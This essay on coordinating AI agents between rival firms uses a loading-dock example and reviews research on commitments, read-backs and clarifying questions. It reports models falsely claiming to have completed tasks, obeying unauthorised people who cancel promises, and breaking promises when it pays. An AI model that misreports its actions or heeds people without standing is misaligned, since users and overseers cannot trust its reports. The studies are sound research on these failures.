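The older standard FIPA-ACL instead defined messages by the agents' beliefs and intentions. Under such a definition, A properly reports that the dock will be free only if A believes it will. B can't check whether A believes this, because B sees only A's messages and trucks.

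In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh objected that such definitions don't suit most applications, because the agents are independent and differ in design, and nobody can determine their beliefs and intentions in a uniform way. Liu summarizes the objection as saying that a standard is useless if nobody can test whether an agent complies with it. Liu also blames the standard's failure on its elaborate shared vocabularies and its poor fit with the Web. Singh's objection applies at least as strongly to a language model, which has no list of beliefs that an outsider could look up.

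Singh's alternative was to define a message by its public effect. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, give the example of a football match, where the referee saying "foul" makes it a foul, whatever the referee privately thinks, but a player shouting the same word changes nothing. Similarly, a "quote" can mean either the last price on an exchange or an offer to sell. Only the offer commits the seller, and if the buyer accepts it, the buyer owes the price and the seller owes the goods. Two firms that agree on these effects in advance don't need to inspect each other's agents to know who owes what.

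### Any order that keeps the promises

Defining messages by their commitments also makes a fixed script unnecessary. Yolum and Singh's example is NetBill, a protocol for buying goods online. The customer asks for a quote, the merchant sends one, and the customer accepts. The merchant then sends the encrypted goods, the customer sends a payment order, and the merchant sends a receipt with the decryption key.

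A merchant that follows this script can't advertise by sending a quote that nobody requested, or deliver first and ask for payment later, as sellers of trial software do, even though neither would harm anyone. Yolum and Singh instead list which commitments each message creates or ends. The agents can then take the steps in any order that leaves no commitment unmet at the end, and a planning program can work out which steps to take. In *Commitment Machines*, Yolum and Singh use the same idea to make an existing protocol more flexible.

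Chopra and colleagues illustrate this freedom with a small purchase protocol. Once the buyer has sent a request, the buyer can pay and the seller can ship at any time. Their checking tool found 12 complete orders in which the two agents could send and receive the three messages, including some where the payment arrives before the request. The tool also finds design faults before anyone builds an agent, such as letting both agents fill in the "paid" field.

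At the dock, a script might require A to announce that it is leaving, B to confirm that it is coming, and A to leave only after that. If A finishes early and leaves without waiting for B's confirmation, it has broken the script but no promise. If the agents track commitments instead, B has no reason to treat A's harmless early departure as a defection. This argument rests on how commitments are designed, since neither paper measures how often agents misjudge each other. Yolum and Singh also don't account for lost or delayed messages, and their agents reasoned with formal logic, which keeps track of promises more reliably than language models do.

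### Promises an agent can't keep

A has promised to write to B by 13:20 if the Leeds truck is late. Suppose A's model runs only when a message comes in. Nothing triggers it at 13:15, so B gets no warning and A breaks a promise it had no way to keep.

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises like this, which nothing in the agent's tools or setup can carry out. The researchers gave agents 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." Some agents had no tools, and others had basic ones such as a clock and a calculator. Three further setups added a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass work to human staff. The researchers tested four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and, separately, GPT-6.1 Sol.

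Without tools or any information about their setup, the open models failed in 45.9 per cent of their replies. They made an empty promise in 37.2 per cent and claimed to have already done something in 8.7 per cent ("Done! I've set a reminder"). GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 per cent, mostly because it said plainly that it couldn't help later.

The figure for the open models is probably too high. GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the replies, including its own, and human annotators who checked a sample agreed with only 69 per cent of the failures it flagged. After correcting for false alarms, Tang and colleagues put the rate at 31.5 per cent at least. The rate also depends on the requests used, since those written from templates led to failure about twice as often as those taken from real voice commands (51.7 against 26.2 per cent).

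A scheduler reduced the open models' failure rate to 14.8 per cent. But some agents still promised a reminder and never set one. Excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details, this happened with 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed the scheduler or a similar tool. The table shows how three fixes changed the open models' results, in percentage points.

| Fix | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Refusals of feasible requests, with a scheduler |
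|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model what its setup can do | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also tell it when it may promise | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and rewrite the faulty ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

None of the fixes got the models to use the scheduler reliably. Rewriting a reply removes the false promise but doesn't set the reminder. That would still help B, which can plan around an agent that admits it can't send a warning. At the dock, it would be better for A's harness to schedule the 13:15 check as soon as A sends the form, so that keeping the promise doesn't depend on the model calling a tool.

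### Who can cancel a promise

An agent can also break a promise because it wrongly believes that someone has released it. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) placed an assistant in a team's chat, where it promised one member to do something once a condition was met, such as booking a room for Alice when the agenda was final. Later, someone told it not to. Alice has the right to release the assistant from its promise, and so does anyone authorised by her or by company policy. A colleague without her permission doesn't, and by default neither does her manager.

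The researchers wrote 1,440 scripted episodes that varied the speaker, the wording and the length of the wait. In half of them, a paragraph in the assistant's instructions stated who could cancel. They ran six models and reported results for 1,080 of the episodes.

The smaller models often lost track of a valid cancellation. When Alice cancelled, Qwen3.5-9B usually acknowledged it but still booked the room in 69 per cent of runs. Larger models remembered cancellations but accepted them from anyone. Without the policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89 per cent of runs when a colleague told it directly to cancel, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83 per cent. When Alice had cancelled and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in at least two thirds of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8 per cent.

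A warehouse clerk at the dock might tell A that B won't be coming today. A believes its promise no longer holds, so it leaves its truck where it is. B then arrives to find the dock full, and A has unknowingly broken its promise.

#### The rule and the ledger

Stating the rule made the larger models much less likely to drop the promise without asking after a direct or indirect message from someone without standing. The share of runs in which this happened fell from 64 to 21 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B and from 28 to 1 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol. Stating the rule did little to help models that lost track. Qwen3.5-9B still carried out 62 per cent of the promises that Alice or her delegate had cancelled, compared with 67 per cent before, and for gpt-6-luna this share rose from 21 to 49 per cent.

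Wei and colleagues then gave five of the models a ledger in which the agent records each promise, its creditor and whether it is open, released, done or on hold. The agent sees the ledger again after every message. With the ledger, even without the stated rule, Qwen3.5-9B carried out only 6 per cent of cancelled promises, and Gemma-4-12B's share fell from 53 to 4 per cent. But the models also recorded invalid cancellations in 42 to 85 per cent of the runs that had one, and then acted on these wrong entries. The table shows how often each model did everything right.

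| Model | Neither | Rule only | Ledger only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 44% | 33% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35% | 63% | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 36% | 59% | 35% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 35% | 27% | 40% |
| gpt-6-luna | 29% | 49% | 43% | 83% |

The combination scored highest for all five models, but only gpt-6-luna's gain over the rule alone is too large to be explained by chance. Some of the remaining errors were unrelated to cancellation. With neither aid, gpt-6-luna failed to carry out 36 per cent of the promises that nobody had cancelled.

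An outdated record can be worse than no record. In one test, the researchers supplied a correct record of the promise and its creditor but did not update it when Alice cancelled. Gemma-4-12B then carried out 74 per cent of cancelled promises, compared with 53 per cent when it had no record, because the commitment was still marked as open. A and B should therefore store the current stage of each commitment along with its four parts, and note who last changed it.

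The speakers in these episodes all belonged to the team's workspace, although some of their reports were false. An outsider may mislead an agent on purpose. For example, a rival haulier that wants the dock has a reason to tell A that B isn't coming. Firms can block the simplest version of this without relying on a model by having A's software accept a release only in a typed message from B's own address.

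### A handshake before the work starts

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) organise a whole team of agents around commitment records in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*. One agent proposes a task, with the result it wants and a test for completion. The second agent is not committed until it accepts that exact version, and later changes need a new agreement. When the second agent submits the result, the first checks the evidence against the test before marking the commitment as discharged. If the commitment fails, the first agent closes it and can reassign the work.

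The researchers tested this on Claw-Eval, a set of office-style tasks that use several online services, some of which are deliberately made to fail. They divided the tools among the agents so that no agent could finish a task alone. With GPT-5.4, the team scored 72.8, compared with 66.5 for the best of ten other ways of organising it. With the much smaller Qwen3-4B, the scores were 63.0 and 44.3.

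They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. With GPT-5.4, the score fell to 56.6 without the life-cycle stages and to 46.7 without the protocol for proposing, accepting and reporting. These large drops suggest that the exchange around the record matters at least as much as the record, although each figure is an average over only three runs. The study didn't count misread messages, so some of the gain may come from better recovery from service failures. The agents reported every such failure and worked around 67 per cent of them.

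The agent that asks for the work also decides whether the result passes. Because the agents all had the same goal, this design looks safer than it is. Between rival firms, the requesting agent could reject good work to avoid paying for it, so somebody else would have to apply the test.

### Checking a claim by repeating the search

The receiver can check some claims itself. *G2CP* (Ben Khaled and Monticolo, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that share a knowledge graph, a database of things and the links between them. An agent sends an exact search that starts from bearing B-4521, instead of asking for "the repair procedure for the bearing". Each kind of message creates a commitment. For example, an agent that reports a result commits to the claim that the result is in the graph, and the receiver can repeat the search to check.

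On 500 invented questions about maintaining a hydraulic press, agents answered 67 per cent correctly when they wrote to each other in free text, 74 per cent with JSON messages and 90 per cent with the protocol. Miscommunication caused 31 per cent of the failures with free text, 19 per cent with JSON and none with the protocol. On 21 real cases from two companies, the protocol led to 18 correct diagnoses, against 11 with free text.

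It's unclear how much of this comes from the commitments, because Ben Khaled and Monticolo never tested a version without them. They did remove some other features, and accuracy fell to 82 per cent without exact identifiers. The answers to the invented questions were also in the graph, which favours a protocol made of graph searches.

The method suits two firms only if they share a database, and only for claims about what the database contains. B could repeat a search to confirm that A's booking is recorded as 14:00, but that wouldn't show whether A's truck will have left by then. If the booking is wrong, every repeated search will return the same wrong time.

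### What a record can't settle

A commitment is easier to check when it names an exact result that the creditor can see. The firms can test "no truck in the dock at 14:00" but not "A will keep the dock reasonably clear". The coding agent that promised a check at lines 100 to 104 of a file was exact, but its partner couldn't read the file. If A says its truck left at 13:58 and B says 14:20, the firms need evidence that both trust, such as footage from a gate camera with a reliable clock. The cost of the camera is reasonable for a dock in daily use but probably not for a single delivery.

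A missed deadline can also have an innocent cause that the creditor can't see. Chopra and colleagues describe a seller that has shipped its goods, received no payment, and can't tell whether the buyer never sent the money or the payment message is late. They suggest sending a reminder each day, up to five times. Sending one reminder before retaliating takes an agent very little effort, and might have prevented the feud at the dock.

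A record lets rival firms see when a promise has been broken, but breaking it can still be profitable. Tang and colleagues cite research in which models broke public promises when doing so benefited them. The firms therefore have to set a penalty for each breach, such as a fee or the loss of the next day's slot.

The consequences make it more important that the record is right. Liu proposes that each side keep its own ledger of their shared commitments, and that both sign important changes. Liu runs the part of this system that serves a single owner, but has not tested it between owners. Signatures prove that both sides agreed to the same text, but the text can be wrong. Suppose A's model enters 13:00 London time instead of 14:00 by mistake, and both agents sign. B's truck arrives at 13:00 and finds A still unloading. This time A is in breach and owes the fee, although it always planned to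 leave at 14:00. The firms could argue about what A's earlier, loosely worded message meant, but A has little ground to dispute a definite hour that both sides signed. A therefore needs to find out what B has understood before it signs.

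## What do acknowledgements and read-backs add?

Before A signs anything, it can ask B to say what B thinks the message means. Many replies that sound reassuring don't do this. B could answer "We'll be out by 2" in any of these ways:

| Kind of reply | Example | What A learns | What A still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | "Got it" | The message arrived | Which hour B has in mind |
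| Read-back | "I understand that the dock is free from 12:00 UTC" | How B read the hour | Whether B wants the dock |
| Acceptance | "Agreed, we'll take it" | B accepts | What B thinks it has accepted |

B can understand an offer and reject it, or accept an offer it has misread. Two firms that want to rely on a promise therefore need both a read-back and an acceptance.

### Restating the hour

Suppose B reads back, "Out by 2, then it's ours." A recognises its own words and confirms them, but B's truck still arrives an hour early.

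Now suppose the firms have agreed to read times back in UTC, the world's reference time. On 12 October, clocks in London are one hour ahead of UTC and B's are two hours ahead. A's 2 o'clock is 13:00 UTC, but B took "2" to mean its own local time, so it reads back 12:00 UTC. A's software compares this with 13:00 and detects the error before the truck sets off.

Restating the hour works because B has to use its time zone assumption to do so. For the same reason, the hour in the read-back should come from B's booking. If B's model writes the read-back separately, it might convert the hour correctly there and still book the wrong slot. A should compare the read-back with its own plan, because if A typed 15:00 when it meant 14:00, comparing the read-back with the message wouldn't reveal the mistake.

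The firms mean different things by "free from" (truck gone or floor clear). B would reveal the difference by reading back "We start unloading at 13:00 UTC", but not by repeating "free from 13:00 UTC". A read-back won't cover something A never mentioned, such as roadworks at the gate, so B has to ask about that.

### Why confirmation never ends

A now has to decide whether to answer the read-back. If A replies only when something is wrong and its correction is lost, B will take the silence for approval. If A always replies, it can't tell whether its confirmation arrived. B could confirm the confirmation, but then B couldn't tell whether that message arrived.

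Gray introduced the coordinated attack problem in 1978. In the version in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), two divisions of an army are camped on two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley below. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour to get from one camp to the other and may get lost or captured. The generals never attack, even though the messenger gets through every time that night.

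To see why, suppose some plan works, and take the one that needs the fewest deliveries. The general who sends the last message can't know whether it arrives, and so must attack either way. Since the plan guarantees a joint attack, the other general must attack even if that message never comes. The plan would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that no working plan needs fewer deliveries. A plan with no deliveries can't work either, because the second general would never hear of the attack.

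Halpern and Moses explain this result using common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. They prove that the generals can attack only if their attack is common knowledge. Each delivered message adds at most one level of "A knows that B knows", so no number of deliveries can make the attack common knowledge.

Uncertain timing causes the same difficulty even if every message arrives. In an example from *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996), Alice's message is sure to reach Bob within a nanosecond, but he doesn't know exactly when she sent it. Each further level of knowledge takes another nanosecond, so they never reach common knowledge. A shared clock and a timestamp on the message would solve this, but real clocks never agree exactly.

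Fagin and colleagues suggest getting around this problem by measuring time more coarsely or accepting less than perfect coordination. Both are possible at a loading dock, where a second either way doesn't matter and A can leave some time before B arrives.

### The electronic mail game

Accepting some risk doesn't help if the confirmations go on indefinitely. In *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989), two players have to coordinate, but only one learns which of two games they are playing. Their computers automatically confirm each message until one gets lost. Rubinstein shows that even a long chain of "I know that you know" leaves the players in a very different position than common knowledge would.

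Suppose one message in ten gets lost. If a player has sent a message and heard nothing back, either its message got lost (10 per cent) or the message arrived and the reply got lost (0.9 × 0.1 = 9 per cent). The chance that its own message got lost is therefore 10/19, or 53 per cent.

Suppose also that a player loses more by acting alone than it gains by acting together. A player that has received no message holds back, because probably none was sent. A player that sent the first message and got no reply thinks its partner most likely never received it, so it holds back too. A player whose reply went unanswered then holds back for the same reason, and the same reasoning applies after any number of confirmations. *Faulty Communication* finds that this result still holds under more realistic timing and can extend to more than two players.

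The players do better without any confirmations. If the informed player sends one message and acts, and the other player acts only if it receives the message, they succeed whenever the message arrives, which is nine times out of ten. If the payoff is 1 for acting together and −2 for acting alone, the informed player's expected payoff is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, and the other player never acts alone. So the firms should fix in advance how many replies there will be and who acts on which one.

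### Copies work better than more replies

Halpern and Moses note that the generals could coordinate with high probability if they didn't require certainty. Suppose again that each message has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost, independently of the others. B acts when it receives A's message, and A acts only when it receives B's acknowledgement. B acts alone when A's message arrives but the acknowledgement doesn't, which happens 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 per cent of the time. If B sends three copies of the acknowledgement, A misses all three once in a thousand times, and the chance that B acts alone falls to 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.09 per cent.

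| Messages | Both act | Neither acts | Only one acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message and acknowledgement | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| The same, but B waits for A to confirm the acknowledgement | 72.9% | 19% | 8.1% |
| Message and three copies of the acknowledgement | 89.9% | 10% | 0.09% |
| Three copies of each | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Another round of confirmation hardly reduces the mismatch and makes it less likely that both agents act. Sending extra copies of the same message is far more effective, provided the losses are independent. If the network is down for ten minutes, three copies sent in the same second will all be lost, so B should space them out or send one by another route. As with retries, all the copies should carry the same identifier.

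The firms can also choose which mismatch to risk. An empty dock costs them less than a blocked one, so A can promise to leave by 14:00 whether or not it hears from B, and B can hold its truck until it receives the promise. A lost message then wastes an hour of dock time, but no truck gets stuck.

This protects against lost messages but not misread ones. In the 99.8 per cent of cases where both act, B may still be acting on the wrong hour.

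### Do two-way transactions dissolve the problem?

Borrill (2026), in *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong*, argues that the generals' problem comes from a choice about how to model communication. In the usual model, a message sent by one side may not reach the other. Borrill would replace messages with two-way transactions, which either complete for both sides or leave both unchanged. A completed transaction would itself be common knowledge, so neither side would need to confirm anything.

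Borrill accepts that the theorems are correct for one-way messages. The claim about transactions also fits the older theory. Fagin and colleagues use a handshake as an example of an act that both parties perform at once, and they show that such acts are common knowledge when they happen. But it is hard to build such an act from signals that take time to cross a cable. If the link fails halfway, one end may have recorded the transaction as complete while the other is still waiting.

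Borrill says this can't happen in Open Atomic Ethernet, a network design his company is working on, but the paper contains no proof or measurement. Halpern and Moses also show that no new fact can become common knowledge in a system with even slight uncertainty about timing. Borrill assumes there is no such uncertainty when he says that both ends finish together.

The question hardly matters for A and B, because two firms that communicate over the internet don't have such a link from end to end. Even if they did, the "2" it delivered would still be ambiguous.

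### What a read-back is worth

Suppose B misreads 5 per cent of A's messages, and A catches 80 per cent of those misreadings when B reads the messages back. Out of 1,000 messages, B misreads 50 and A catches 40 of those errors, which leaves 10, or 1 per cent. In the repeated game, if both firms forgive a tenth of apparent defections, cutting the error rate from 5 to 1 per cent raises cooperation from 76 to 92 per cent.

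That calculation leaves out mistakes in the correcting. B may misread the correction too, and A may object to a read-back that was right. With those included, the misreading rate after a read-back is

ε(1 − c) + εcm + (1 − ε)fh.

Here c is the share of misreadings that A catches, and m is the chance that B also misreads the correction. f is the chance that A objects to a correct read-back, and h is the chance that such an objection causes B to make an error.

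Suppose m is 5 per cent, f is 2 per cent and h is 25 per cent. Then B misreads 2 of the 40 corrections. A also objects to 19 of the 950 correct read-backs and misleads B in about 5 of those cases. Including the 10 misreadings that A doesn't correct, about 17 mistakes remain per 1,000 messages, or 1.7 per cent.

The benefit of read-backs depends heavily on how often B misreads messages without them. If B misreads only one message in a thousand and the other figures stay the same, read-backs raise the error rate from 0.1 to about 0.5 per cent, because A's false corrections cause more errors than the read-backs prevent. Firms whose messages are already clear should therefore let ordinary software compare the fields, since it will almost never flag a correct hour as wrong.

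Read-backs also add messages. Each exchange needs a read-back and an answer to it, and each objection adds another read-back and answer. In the example with 50 misreadings, that comes to 2,118 extra messages, or about 64 for every misreading prevented. This is well worth it if a misreading blocks a dock for an hour, but not if one more message would sort it out. Language models can also ask for confirmation too often, as one did in the test by Kostromin and colleagues.

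### Read-backs between people

People use read-backs where mistakes are dangerous. Pilots repeat a controller's instructions over the radio, and hospital staff who take a laboratory result by telephone repeat it to the caller. The 80 per cent catch rate in the example is an assumption and doesn't come from either setting. A rate for people listening to each other would be a poor guide to how well software compares two times or a language model compares two sentences.

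The I-PASS programme, which hospitals use at shift changes, gives doctors a fixed order for handing over a patient. It ends with something close to a read-back, in which the incoming doctor restates the main points. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) reports that medical errors and preventable harm fell significantly when paediatric training programmes introduced I-PASS.

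The 2014 I-PASS trial tested the whole programme, including standard formats for speaking and writing, so it can't show how much the restating contributed. The fixed order alone might account for most of the improvement. Researchers have also mostly judged such programmes by later medical errors, which don't show whether the incoming doctor understood the handover.

Bishop and colleagues also cite a study of how junior doctors prepare handovers. When information took longer to check, the doctors were more likely to rely on memory, and they made more mistakes. An agent that has to search a long log before confirming a read-back might take a similar shortcut, so A's harness should put the planned hour next to B's answer.

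### What agents do with a clear record

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well one model continues another's unfinished work. In 386 of the tasks, the first agent had been working on a customer's order and had usually already changed the delivery address. The second agent had to report the state of the order from either the end of the transcript or a structured summary of about the same length.

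In 19 of these tasks, both the transcript and the summary clearly recorded that the change was complete. Six models tried each task, and they changed the address again in 2 of 114 attempts with the summary and in none with the transcript. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus each did so once, on the same task. Across all 386 tasks, the models repeated the change in 18 of 2,316 attempts with the summary and 12 with the transcript. An agent can therefore repeat a step that is clearly recorded as done, but this is rare.

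The models' reports are more informative about read-backs. Each report is like the first half of a read-back, in which the receiver states how it sees the situation, but nobody corrects it. The models correctly listed the completed change in 87.3 per cent of reports with the summary, compared with 77.3 per cent with the transcript. They got the order's status right about 93 per cent of the time in both cases. In a separate set of conversation tasks, they correctly reported a running total that had changed along the way only 68.4 per cent of the time with the summary. A sender that compared these reports with its own records would have found many errors to correct.

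Better reports didn't lead to fewer surplus address changes. The whole history contained at most one change in 95.3 per cent of attempts with the summary and 95.5 per cent with the transcript. This is weak evidence that reporting and acting are separate skills, because the first agent had already made more than one change in about 4 per cent of cases, which left almost no room for improvement.

A receiver can have all the right facts and still get part of the job wrong. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the correct final state outright, it met every requirement in only 85.3 per cent of the 739 tasks that tested how models continue the work.

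### Checking a handover against a log

Bishop and colleagues instead checked handovers by comparing a person's report with a computer log. Thirteen people played a game in which they fetched items and carried messages for five patients. After ten minutes they had to stop and write a report for a successor. The log recorded their movements and deliveries but not their conversations. Software turned the report and the log into typed facts, marked contradictions and removed facts that later events had made outdated. The language model GPT-4.1-mini then wrote a new report from what was left.

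The researchers estimated how much searching a successor would waste because of false statements. The median was 136 units for the players' own reports and 46 for the reconciled ones. When the same model received the report and the log directly, without the comparison step, the figure was 180. Its version kept the players' mistakes and added new ones.

These are estimates based on the game's layout and rules, because no successor used the reports. The advantage over the direct method also disappeared with a stronger model, GPT-5.6-terra, which wrote equally good reports directly from the two sources. A separate comparison step may matter less as models improve.

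Most of the false statements left in the reconciled reports concerned things the log hadn't recorded, such as what a patient had asked for. A read-back has the same limit, because the sender can catch an error only if it has a reliable record of its own to compare it with. If A and B work from the same wrong schedule, the read-back will match and the truck will still come at the wrong time.

Neither study has a receiver restate a message so that the sender can correct it. Khatua and colleagues saw some successful pairs of coding agents confirm a division of work, but they didn't compare pairs that had to do this with pairs that didn't. A proper test would give pairs of agents the same ambiguous messages and the same number of turns. Some pairs would repeat each message word for word, others would restate it in different terms, and the rest could use the turns as they liked. The last group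 is needed to tell whether any improvement comes from repeating or restating messages, since it might come only from having more time to talk.

### Read-backs between rivals

In *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, Halpern observes that research on distributed systems mostly studies processes that run whatever protocol a designer gives them. The danger in such systems is failure rather than self-interest. Two competing firms, however, may follow the agreed steps and still look for ways to use them to their own advantage.

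B could deliberately read back 12:00 UTC, hoping A's model will confirm it without checking. A could "correct" an accurate read-back after learning how badly B needs the dock. The firms can guard against both by agreeing that a read-back never changes a promise. To change the hour, A would have to cancel the old promise under the agreed rules and send a new one. B should also restate only what it understood A to promise, because revealing why it wants the dock could help A bargain.

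A record of read-backs also makes later accusations easier to judge. If B read back the wrong hour and A confirmed it, both firms can see that they made a mistake, and neither has grounds to retaliate. But if B read back the right hour and still came early, it has a much weaker claim to have misread the message.

If A was 90 per cent sure beforehand that B was honest, cutting the misreading rate from 5 to 1 per cent lowers the chance that an apparent defection was innocent from about one in three to one in twelve. This helps A recognise a cheat, but it also makes A more likely to blame an honest B whose software enters the wrong hour after a correct read-back. B would then need its booking log to show what happened.

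## When should an agent ask before it acts?

A read-back exposes B's misreading only if A notices the mistake. B can also ask about anything it is unsure of before it sends the truck, such as "Is that 2 o'clock in London or 2 o'clock here?" But asking about everything would take up both agents' time and delay the trucks, so B needs a way to decide which questions are worth asking.

### The ask-or-act rule

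Let p be the chance that B has misread a message, and L the loss if it acts on the misreading. If B acts at once, its expected loss is pL. If B asks first, it pays a cost c in money and delay. The question resolves a share r of the misreadings and B still acts on the rest, so its expected loss is c + p(1 − r)L. Asking is cheaper when

c + p(1 − r)L < pL,

which simplifies to

p × r × L > c.

Decision theorists call the left side the value of information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work by Dennis Lindley and Ronald Howard in the 1950s and 1960s.

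Suppose B misreads 5 per cent of messages like A's, a blocked dock costs £40, a question costs 50p, and asking resolves 80 per cent of the misreadings. The question is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × £40 = £1.60, more than three times its cost. Over 1,000 such messages, acting at once leads to 50 blocked docks and costs £2,000. Asking every time costs £900, of which £500 is for the questions and £400 is for the ten remaining misreadings.

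Now suppose A writes, "Leave the empty pallets by the door," and the yard has two doors. B has a 20 per cent chance of picking the wrong one, but moving the pallets afterwards costs only £2. With r and c unchanged, a question is worth 0.2 × 0.8 × £2 = 32p and costs 50p. B should pick a door without asking, although it is four times as likely to be wrong as it was about the hour.

The wording of the question affects r. If B asks, "Can you confirm 2 o'clock?", A will probably say yes with London time in mind. If a question like that resolves only 20 per cent of the misreadings, its value is 40p, so it isn't worth asking either.

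The rule also limits follow-up questions. A's answer about the time zone cuts the chance of a misreading to 1 per cent. A second, equally effective question would be worth 32p, so B should not ask it.

The hardest number to estimate is p. B had no doubt on the morning of the mix-up, because "2" looked clear. One way to measure doubt is to have the model interpret a request several times and ask only if the interpretations differ. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight interpretations per request. With GPT-5.4, the method led to slightly fewer wrong assumptions than no guidance on two tests and slightly more on a third. It would also miss the error at the dock if B's model assumed its own time zone all eight times. A record of past mix-ups is a better guide. After one blocked dock, B's harness can treat every hour given without a time zone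 as doubtful, however sure the model is.

### AgentAsk

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAsk*, built a module that asks questions when one agent hands work to another. They began with an audit of 824 logs from teams of agents, in which several annotators labelled the messages one by one. The annotators agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84 (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two people). They sorted the errors into four types:

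| Error | Share in the audit | Example | Resolved by one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption: a wrong value passes as fact | 36.8% | A student reads a quarter of the remaining pages, and the agent takes a quarter of the whole book | 75.4% |
| Data gap: a needed detail is missing | 29.1% | A plan for a program doesn't cover empty input | 82.5% |
| Referential drift: a name or symbol changes its meaning | 27.3% | An agent mixes up two people's totals from two rounds of an egg hunt | 58.3% |
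| Capability gap: the agent lacks the skill | 6.8% | Asked how much a tree has grown, an "economist" agent answers "2 years" | 49.5% |

The shares add up to 100 per cent, so they don't show how often a handoff goes wrong. Many cases of signal corruption are also ordinary reasoning errors that the sender passed on. This helps explain why handoffs look much worse here than in Cemri's and Pitre's audits, which counted reasoning errors separately or looked at whole runs.

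The last column comes from later tests of the module. The results look encouraging for the dock example, which assumed that a question resolves 80 per cent of misreadings, because a missing time zone is a data gap. But Lin and colleagues appear to count an error as resolved when the module determines that no further question is needed, so an error would count as resolved even if the module had accepted a wrong answer.

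#### Whether, whom and what to ask

At each handoff, the module receives the task, the message, the names of the sender and recipient, and the recent history. It decides whether to ask, chooses an agent to ask, and writes one short question. It has instructions to let a message through if the missing detail is obvious from context or wouldn't change the result. It usually questions the sender, who then revises the message. If an agent lacks a capability the work requires, the module suggests passing the work to a more suitable agent.

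To train the module, Lin and colleagues first had a large model label handoffs from old logs with the question it would have asked, if any. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B or in some tests Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, to imitate the large model's labels.

Imitation can't teach the module which questions are worth asking, so the researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and receives rewards. The module gained a point for asking a question that needed no follow-up, lost a point for asking one that did, and scored zero for staying silent. It also received a penalty for asking often and a small bonus for following the output format. A further reward depended on whether the whole team got the task right, and its weight increased during training.

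The module helped much less when its training did not reward effective questions. On a programming test, a team solved 79.0 per cent of the problems without the module and 83.6 per cent with the fully trained module. When training rewarded only the team's final result, the team solved 79.7 per cent and took 23 per cent longer than it did without the module.

#### Results

Adding the AgentAsk module to four existing frameworks for teams of agents raised their average scores on five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge by 3.29 to 3.45 percentage points, depending on the framework. All the teams ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In a second set of runs with different settings, the average gains were 2.56 to 3.34 points. The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 4.69 per cent, but that figure comes from a version that used GPT-5 to ask the questions.

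On grade-school maths in one framework, AgentAsk made the team 8 per cent slower and raised its costs by 4.9 per cent. When GPT-5 asked the questions instead, the team was 29 per cent slower and its costs rose by 34 per cent. AgentAsk's extra time reached 19 per cent on one test, although the abstract gives it as below 10 per cent.

Lin and colleagues also tried other models as the questioner. The table shows the average gain in percentage points across the five tests for three of the frameworks.

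| Who asks the questions | GPTSwarm | MaAS | MasRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.58 | 4.69 | 4.40 |
| AgentAsk on Qwen, fully trained | 3.32 | 3.45 | 3.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini, untrained | 1.05 | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| AgentAsk on Llama, fully trained | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| AgentAsk on Qwen, imitation only | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

The method gained much less with Llama than with Qwen, so a firm that trained its own module could not count on 3 points.

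#### A question or a second opinion?

GPT-4o-mini is the most useful comparison in the table because the agents also run on it. When it asked the questions, the teams gained only about one point. Much of the larger gain with GPT-5 could come from a better model noticing the agents' mistakes.

The published examples support this. In the book example, the module asks whether "one quarter" refers to the pages left after Monday. The task already said so, but the agent had misread it, so the question gave the agent no new information and worked as a hint to check its answer. At the dock, however, only A knows which 2 o'clock it meant, so B's model can't find out by checking.

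The researchers could not separate the two effects because they did not test a version in which the same module corrected messages without asking anyone, or one in which it only told the sender to check its work. Their results show that a trained module between agents can improve a team's answers, but not how much of the improvement came from asking.

### What questions to users show

In several studies from 2026, an assistant questions a user instead of another agent. The simulated users know what they want and have no reason to mislead, so they are easier to question than a rival's agent. But the studies measure things that AgentAsk doesn't, such as how quickly a question loses its value.

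#### When it is too late to ask

Gulati and colleagues gave agents 84 tasks, each missing the goal, an input such as a data source, a constraint, or background knowledge. The user supplied the missing item at a fixed point in the run, whether or not the agent asked. For two of the tests, the table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Test and missing item | Never supplied | After 10% of the run | After 50% | After 90% | Known from the start |
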